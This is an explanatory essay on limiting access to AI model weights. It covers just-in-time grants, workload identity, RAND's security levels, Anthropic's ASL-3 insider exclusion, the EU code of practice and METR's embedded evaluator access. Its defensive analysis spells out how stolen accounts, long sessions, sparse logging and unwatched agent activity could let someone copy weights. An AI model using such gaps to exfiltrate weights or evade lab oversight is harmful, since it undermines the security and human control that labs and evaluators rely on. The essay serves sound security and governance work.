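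The marketing software company Emarsys has a simpler arrangement, built on Google's tool. Its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* requires a peer or manager to approve requests during business hours, but gives full access without approval during on-call hours. If on-call hours cover everything outside a 40-hour working week, approval is required for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. Someone who had stolen an engineer's account could wait until the evening. Requiring approval at all hours would mean waking a second person for every night-time repair, so many companies would make the same choice.

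### From 33,600 hours to 240

The usual argument for just-in-time access counts the hours during which accounts have a permission. Suppose that 200 people at a lab can always read a storage account full of checkpoints. Their exposure in a week is

200 × 168 = 33,600 person-hours

Now suppose that the lab replaces this standing access with four-hour grants. In a typical week 30 people need the checkpoints, and each takes two grants:

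30 × 2 × 4 = 240 person-hours

That is a 99.3% reduction. The number of people with access in a given week falls by a factor of about 6.7, and the hours of access per person fall by a factor of 21, so the time limit contributes more than the shorter list of people.

Vendors of access tools make similar calculations. Tenable's *How to Implement Just-in-Time Access* points out that someone with access for a 40-hour working week lacks it for the other 128 hours, and concludes that just-in-time access can reduce risk by 75% or more. But hours of exposure are not the same as risk. The 99.3% figure applies to an attacker who steals an account at random and tries it only once.

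### What the figure leaves out

A more patient thief can stay signed in to a stolen account and wait for its owner to request access. In the example, 30 of the 200 accounts receive a grant each week, so the stolen account has a 15% chance of receiving one within a week. If the 30 people are chosen at random each week, the chance within four weeks is 1 − 0.85^4, or about 48%. The thief may be able to wait that long, because companies can let sign-in sessions last up to 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*.

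A four-hour grant leaves enough time to copy a model's weights. At an illustrative speed of one gigabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 33 minutes. AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* warns that a TEAM session started just before the grant expires can remain valid afterwards, and recommends short sessions, such as one hour. By default, TEAM's activity log does not record reads of stored files, so an investigator might need other records to learn whether anyone had copied a checkpoint.

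A thief who controls an eligible account may not have to wait, because he can request access in its owner's name. If the policy approves requests automatically, all 200 accounts are as useful to the thief as before, since their effective access includes whatever their users can grant themselves. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, helps only if the system requires it again. Microsoft notes that users who have already provided it in the same session might not be prompted again when they activate a role. An administrator can require a fresh check each time, but a single check then covers any other roles the user activates within ten minutes.

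Human approval can stop an impostor only if the approver looks closely. If each approver accepts a false request with probability *q*, a false request that needs two independent approvals succeeds with probability *q*². If both approvers accept 20% of false requests, 4% get through, and if both accept 90%, 81% get through. In practice, the second approver may also check less carefully because the first has already agreed.

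Approvers of temporary access have an easier job than managers in a periodic review. In the example, there are 60 requests a week, each for work that someone plans to do now, and the approver can ask the requester about it. A manager in the earlier example had 520 entitlements to check, many of them years old. So approvers are likely to make better decisions than managers, though those decisions may soon get worse if the same approver has to answer 60 requests a day.

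The 240 hours also omit emergency access. Companies keep *break-glass* accounts for repairs that can't wait for an approver. If five administrators in the example have permanent emergency roles, they add 5 × 168 = 840 person-hours a week, three and a half times the exposure from ordinary grants. The total reduction is then 96.8%, and most of the remaining access belongs to the most powerful accounts.

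IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* recommends strict time limits, detailed logs and immediate alerts to stop emergency access from becoming a permanent back door. Bistolfi and colleagues go further and propose emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and must request them from several approvers. That would remove the 840 hours, but it fails if the emergency affects the approval system. AWS advises companies to arrange another way in because TEAM may not work during a regional outage. A lab probably needs at least one account that works without the tool. The lab can keep that account's credential offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

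### A training run that outlasts the grant

Temporary access suits a person with a short task. A 60-day training run needs to read data and write checkpoints for 1,440 hours. With Microsoft's 24-hour maximum, a researcher would have to activate the role every day for 60 days, and one missed activation could stop the run from saving its progress. AWS's 8,000-hour grant would last long enough, but the researcher would also have access for all that time.

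AWS's *Configure the session duration in IAM Identity Center* (2025) lists a separate type of session for background work, "user background sessions". But a job that runs in a person's name still depends on that person, who may change teams or leave before it finishes.

The run therefore needs an identity of its own. Creating a service account with permanent access and putting its key in the job's settings would provide one, but would also bring back standing access. Suppose the 200 people used to run 40 such jobs under their own accounts. If each job now has an always-on account, the jobs add 40 × 168 = 6,720 hours of exposure a week, 28 times as much as the human grants. The total is 6,960 hours, so the reduction in exposure is about 79% instead of 99.3%.

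The job accounts may still be safer than the figure implies, because each can have much narrower permissions than a person's account. A run might be allowed to read one dataset and add files to one checkpoint directory, but not to delete anything or open other models' weights. The more serious problem is the key, a long-lived credential that can outlast the run.

### Short-lived tokens for a verified job

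*Workload identity* removes the permanent key. A *workload* is a running program, such as a training job, and the system that started the program confirms its identity. A typical exchange goes as follows.

1. The scheduler starts the job, and the cluster gives it a signed statement of which job it is.
2. The job sends the statement to the cloud's identity service.
3. The identity service checks the signature and looks up what that job may do.
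4. If everything matches, the service returns an access token that works for a limited time, such as an hour.
5. Software inside the job repeats the exchange before the token expires.

When the job ends, the cluster stops confirming its identity, and the last token soon expires. Giving each job its own identity also avoids the problems with logs and revocation that OpenAI had with its shared credential.

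AWS (2026) describes the same benefit for its own services, which use temporary credentials from roles instead of keys that developers write into code. After the July incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, recommended narrow, short-lived credentials to prevent the compromise of one component from leading to a full breach. Aembit, which sells identity software for programs, adds that a company should prevent one workload from reusing a credential issued to another.

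A shorter token lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but it also leaves less time to repair a failed identity service before jobs lose access. If a token lasts for time *L* and the job renews it after 80% of that time, the job can survive any outage shorter than 0.2*L*.

| Token lifetime | Longest time a stolen token works | Failure the job can always survive |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
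| 1 hour | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours 48 minutes |

With one-hour tokens, a 60-day run renews its access about 1,800 times, so even a rare renewal fault will probably occur at least once. When it does, a well-written job keeps training and retries the checkpoint save, but a badly written one crashes the first time it is denied access and loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

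As in the Codex case, short-lived tokens give little protection against an intruder who controls the program that receives them. Even if each token expires quickly, the job has continuous access for 60 days, so the lab still has to keep the job's permissions narrow.

Programs can also use just-in-time access for occasional tasks. Google lets service accounts and agents request a role only when they need it, and Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes a similar preview feature for agents. IBM points out that a service account making thousands of requests a day can't wait for a person to approve each one, so a policy has to approve them automatically. An evaluation job could read new checkpoints for ten minutes each night and have no access for the rest of the day. An intruder who controlled the job could make the same request, but a policy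 could refuse it outside the scheduled time.

### Old scripts and outside services

Short-lived tokens are easiest to adopt for new jobs that use a cloud provider's current software, which usually renews tokens automatically. An older script may read a key from a file when it starts and keep using it until it finishes. With a one-hour token, that script will work in a ten-minute test but fail during the first long run. Someone has to find every place the script uses the key and change the code to fetch a new token.

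That can take a lot of work, especially if the people who wrote the scripts have left. The lab can run a small helper program beside the old script that fetches each new token and writes it to the file. This works if the script rereads the file for every request, but not if it reads the file only once.

Outside services are harder to change because the lab doesn't control them. A company that sells training data or a website for tracking experiments may accept only a fixed key. The lab can keep that key in a proxy of the kind Tailscale recommends, but somebody still has to replace the key from time to time.

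A lab that uses several clouds also has to configure each one to trust the system that certifies its jobs' identities. An intruder who stole that system's signing key could pose as any job. The lab would be replacing hundreds of scattered keys with one that it must protect extremely well, which is probably worthwhile if it has the staff to run the system.

### Delay and workarounds

Critics of temporary access argue that people who have to wait for it will find a way around the rules. The time limits on requests give this argument some support. Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours to respond to requests for Entra's own roles, and companies can't change that limit. If nobody responds, the user has to submit a new request. Google's requests also expire after 24 hours. A researcher who asks on Friday evening may find on Monday that the request has expired.

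Average waiting times can hide these cases. If the 60 weekly requests in the example took 30 minutes each, the lab would lose at most 30 working hours a week among 200 people. But if one request to repair a stalled run waited from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, 1,000 GPUs could stand idle for 63 hours. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, that delay would cost $126,000.

Finding the right role also takes time. In a discussion on Google's developer forum, *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, one administrator explained that their company had separate roles for each project to make access more precise. More precise roles mean a longer list to search, a problem OpenAI used GPT-4 to address. Bistolfi and colleagues observe that organisations often create broad roles for fear of slowing people down. A lab that did so with just-in-time grants would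 still give people far too much access, even if it expired on time.

The earlier examples of workarounds, such as the shared passwords in finance and the folders a university researcher opened to everyone, come mostly from places with slow, manual approval. They are weaker evidence about a system that answers most requests within seconds.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that meeting its new, stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That statement covers isolation, monitoring and testing as well as permissions, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from reducing standing access.

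Researchers who dislike asking for access may request 24 hours each time instead of four. In the example, this raises weekly exposure from 240 hours to 1,440, which is still 95.7% below the original figure. It is far worse if a researcher uses one approved grant to copy the checkpoints to a personal directory and never asks again. The copy remains after the grant expires, but AccessManager or any similar tool would record only that the researcher no longer had access.

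A lab can reduce the temptation by making people wait for access only when the wait serves a purpose. It can approve requests for ordinary datasets automatically. Google lets people schedule a grant up to seven days ahead, so a researcher can arrange weekend access on Thursday. For model weights, the lab also has to restrict where an approved person can copy the files.

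## Restricting access to model weights first: RAND's security levels and Anthropic's safeguards

Temporary grants limit how long each person can open a model's weights. A lab can also limit who has access to them at all, before cleaning up its thousands of less important permissions. The most detailed public plan for this is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including senior staff at leading AI companies.

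RAND concentrated on the weights for two reasons. Someone who steals them gets the model without needing the training data, computing power and techniques to build it. The weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's secrets. Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. They take up terabytes, so they are slow to copy and, unlike the model's design, too large for an engineer to memorise.

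### The five security levels

RAND's five levels describe which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
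| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls these one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab could therefore meet SL2 even if hundreds of its employees could copy its best model. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the required equipment did not exist.

Labs that protect their weights first still need sound basic security. The experts disagreed about a great deal, but they overwhelmingly agreed that more specialised measures cannot work without it. At SL1, RAND asks for least privilege, restrictions on account sharing and a log of access, and it generally advises organisations to get one level working well before investing in the next.

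### Copies, people and interfaces

At SL2, a lab keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and monitors copies across its network. RAND treats this centralisation as a prerequisite for many other controls, because a lab can't restrict or log access to a copy it doesn't know about. Suppose a researcher copies a carefully guarded model to a team folder to run a test. Anyone who can open the folder can then take the model without going through the lab's main controls.

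Storage rules become stricter at each level. SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights and central control over where they are stored. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. At SL5, weights that aren't being used in production stay on a network with no outside connection, and even people with approved access can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

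From SL3, RAND also wants fewer people to have authorised access, but its experts disagreed on how few. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to about "the low tens", while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The right number depends largely on why people need access. Cutting the list from 200 researchers to 20 would stop most of them working if they have to load the files themselves, but if they only need to run the model, a lab can remove their right to read the files without stopping their research.

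This is why SL3 requires people to use weights through a software interface that makes them hard to copy. A researcher who wants to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a new dataset, could do so in these steps:

1. The researcher sends the interface the name of the model, the dataset and the training settings.
2. The interface checks that the researcher may use both the model and the dataset.
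3. A service account that can read the weights runs the job on a restricted machine.
4. The job saves the new weights in central storage, and the researcher receives test scores and sample answers.

Researchers can use the weights through an interface without having a file they could copy. RAND wants the interface's code to be simple and to include as little outside software as possible, because a flaw in it could expose every model it serves.

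An interface works best for tasks its designers anticipated. Someone tracing a numerical fault in one layer of a network may need to inspect the numbers directly, and someone testing a new design may need to rearrange the layers. Engineers can add these operations to the interface, but each addition takes time and gives an attacker one more thing to exploit. If researchers have to wait months for an addition, they will ask for direct access instead.

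Limiting the rate at which data can leave gives the lab more time to notice a theft. Copying weights of size *S* at a maximum rate *R* takes

*t* = *S*/*R*

Copying two terabytes of weights takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but about 23 days at one megabyte per second. A service that produces 100,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes per second, so its users would not notice a limit of one megabyte per second.

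The limit suits a research cluster less well, because jobs there constantly move whole checkpoints between machines. A lab would have to apply it at the edge of the cluster and provide another way to send large files out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits are of little use unless somebody notices the transfer. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on the package server for nine days. In that time, an intruder limited to one megabyte per second could have copied about 39% of the two terabytes.

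### Why research knowledge is harder to centralise

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Such an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories all at once, so a lab can't move every copy to one place as it can with a file. Because a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal the insight, an outbound data limit offers no protection.

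They propose five insight security levels, with compartmentalization as the central principle. A lab limits where the complete insight is kept, shares it only with people who need to know it, and separates areas of research more strictly at each higher level. For example, the team that chooses training data might not learn how another team schedules the training. An intruder who took over one researcher's account would then get only part of the method.

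The two lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security and informal need-to-know practices. The third adds formal classification and compartments, divided networks, and controls on insiders. At the fourth and fifth levels, a lab might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would change daily research far more than a new way of loading weights would.

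Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights deserve this protection. As with OpenAI's code repository, that decision is hard to make early. Protecting weights first makes sense partly because a lab can identify them from the day a training run begins. However, it does less to stop a rival that trains its own models from learning the lab's methods.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

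On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not confirmed this.

Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people have to authorise access to model weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, so that its systems can detect and block an unusually large transfer. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

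Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the group of insiders that the standard covers. The policy already excluded insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed this in a post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the policy did not specify which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could get access to them, and he suspected the number might be large. He also objected to a company lowering a requirement just before having to meet it.

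The practical case for the exclusion is that engineers who repair the servers running a model have to work close to its weights, and controls strong enough to stop them from stealing the weights would slow every repair. But Greenblatt also argued that outside criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, and RAND observes that measures against insiders also work against attackers who pose as them. If Anthropic's protections are weak against its own engineers, they are probably also weak against someone who has stolen an engineer's login. The company may do more than its standard requires, and two-party authorisation should help against both insiders and stolen logins.

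In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version also relies more on published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. These reports can give outsiders more detail than a list of required controls, but they leave Anthropic more room to decide which controls are sufficient.

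### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains similar provisions. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The security measures apply to models that may pose large-scale risks, and signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

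| | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 in May 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | As few people as possible, with approval by more than one person | Two people must authorise access | Only the people and software that need it, with an audit at least every six months |
| How weights could leave | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Limits on outbound data | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output |
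| Insiders | Covered | Covered, except those with access to systems that process weights and those working for a state | Covered |

The code also requires a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which would help a lab find the forgotten copy in the team folder. Companies must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, but the code sets no maximum. A company could presumably give 30 people this access, or 300, and still comply if it could justify the number.

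Background checks under the code apply to people who have access to unreleased weights, people who might reasonably obtain it, and people who could obtain it through the systems that manage access. This group is broader than an official access list and comes closer to including everyone with effective access.

### How 20 names become 150

Suppose a lab has reduced the number of researchers who may read the weights of its newest model to 20. Everyone else has to use an interface. The numbers below are invented, but most large labs will have people in each of these positions.

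| Group | People | Why they can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the access list | 20 | They have permission to read the files |
| Cluster administrators | 12 | They control the machines that load the weights |
| People who can submit jobs to the inference servers | 90 | Their jobs run under an account that can read the weights |
| Maintainers of the deployment pipeline | 35 | They can change the software that loads the weights |
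| Holders of backup keys | 8 | They can decrypt the stored copies |

*Inference servers* are the machines that run a finished model to produce its answers. The deployment pipeline installs new software and models on them. The table has 165 entries, but 15 people appear in two groups, so 150 people can reach the weights.

An access review of the storage account would list only the 20 researchers and some service accounts whose names few managers would recognise. Each of the other 130 people has a permission that appears to be for something else, such as submitting an evaluation or restoring a server.

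Using the earlier formula for compartments and the same one-in-a-thousand risk per account, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one account in a year is about 2% for 20 accounts and 14% for 150. Removing ten of the 20 people on the official list would reduce the 14% only to about 13%, even if those ten had no other route to the weights.

The lab would gain much more by changing what the inference servers accept. Of the 90 people who can submit jobs to them, 78 have no other way to reach the weights. If the servers accepted only prompts and a fixed set of tests, instead of researchers' own programs, the number of people who can reach the weights would fall from 150 to 72 and the chance to about 7%. The lab would have to provide another place for experiments that need custom code.

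The remaining groups need different measures:

- For pipeline maintainers, the lab can require a second person to approve every change to the software that loads weights. An urgent repair at night then needs two engineers.
- Cluster administrators are harder to restrict, because they have to control the machines in order to fix them. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to keep data encrypted even while a program is working on it, so that the machine's administrator can't read it. RAND's experts strongly favoured it in 2024, but it was not yet ready for production.
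- Backup keys protect a lab from losing a model as well as from theft. At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a key. That removes the eight key holders from the table, but a lab that loses the main key then loses the weights too.

The list of 150 people also leaves out AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The figures do not show what the agents can access. But if some of the 150 people let agents use their accounts, those accounts will be active for many hours when nobody is watching closely. A lab that gives agents their own identities should include them in the count.

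The same example helps explain the dispute over Anthropic's insiders. The phrase "systems that process model weights" might cover only the 20 researchers and a few administrators if read narrowly, but a broad reading covers nearly everyone in the table. The exclusion would then apply to most of the people best placed to steal a model.

Protecting weights first is still a reasonable strategy, since finding 150 people is far easier than reviewing every entitlement in the lab. But the lab has to trace every system that can read the weights, including the cluster, the pipeline and the backups, and then everyone who controls those systems, which is more work than shortening one list. RAND's plan deals only with theft and copying, so it does little against sabotage like that at ByteDance.

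### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside oversight creates pressure to widen access again, because evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them can't tell what it has left out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access.

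Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops and office space, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues.

Like any newcomers given an existing team's access, METR's staff may also have received permissions the team no longer needs. But evaluators have a better reason than most newcomers for broad access, because they are looking for problems nobody has told them about and so can't list the relevant documents in advance.

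Evaluators have less need for the weights themselves. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. An interface that runs and fine-tunes the model inside the company could meet much of that need without letting evaluators copy the weights. Evaluators also rarely need to change anything, so a lab can make most of their access read-only.

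Outside access is harder to reconcile with RAND's upper levels, because SL4 includes preventing access by third parties. A lab that wanted both SL4 and embedded evaluators would probably have to vet and monitor the evaluators as strictly as its own staff. RAND cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor and took tens of millions of records.

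Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Company laptops reduce this risk because Anthropic can monitor, disable and reclaim them. They don't limit what evaluators remember or discuss with colleagues, so METR has its own compartments. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

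Anthropic also limits what METR can publish. It can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR may tell readers whether it considers the removals justified.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) indicated how redaction works in practice. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate because research insights spread easily, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the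 findings that required special access.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. These funding arrangements address concerns about money, but not Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

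A lab wants to be able to end an employee's access at any moment. If it has the same power over an evaluator who oversees it, it could cut off access after an unwelcome finding, so the evaluator may hesitate to report one. The lab could limit the evaluator's access while reducing this pressure by agreeing on a fixed term in advance. The evaluator's accounts would expire at the end of the assessment unless both sides renewed them. The lab could suspend access earlier only for specified security reasons, and the evaluator would be free to disclose the suspension publicly.

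If one of the six evaluators leaves METR, Anthropic's personnel system won't record it, much as a university's administrators may not hear that a student has left a professor's project. To end that person's access, METR would have to report the departure promptly, and Anthropic would have to close the person's accounts, cancel any tokens and check for jobs still running in their name.

Governments could take part of the decision away from both organisations. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss, METR still needs Anthropic's consent for its access.
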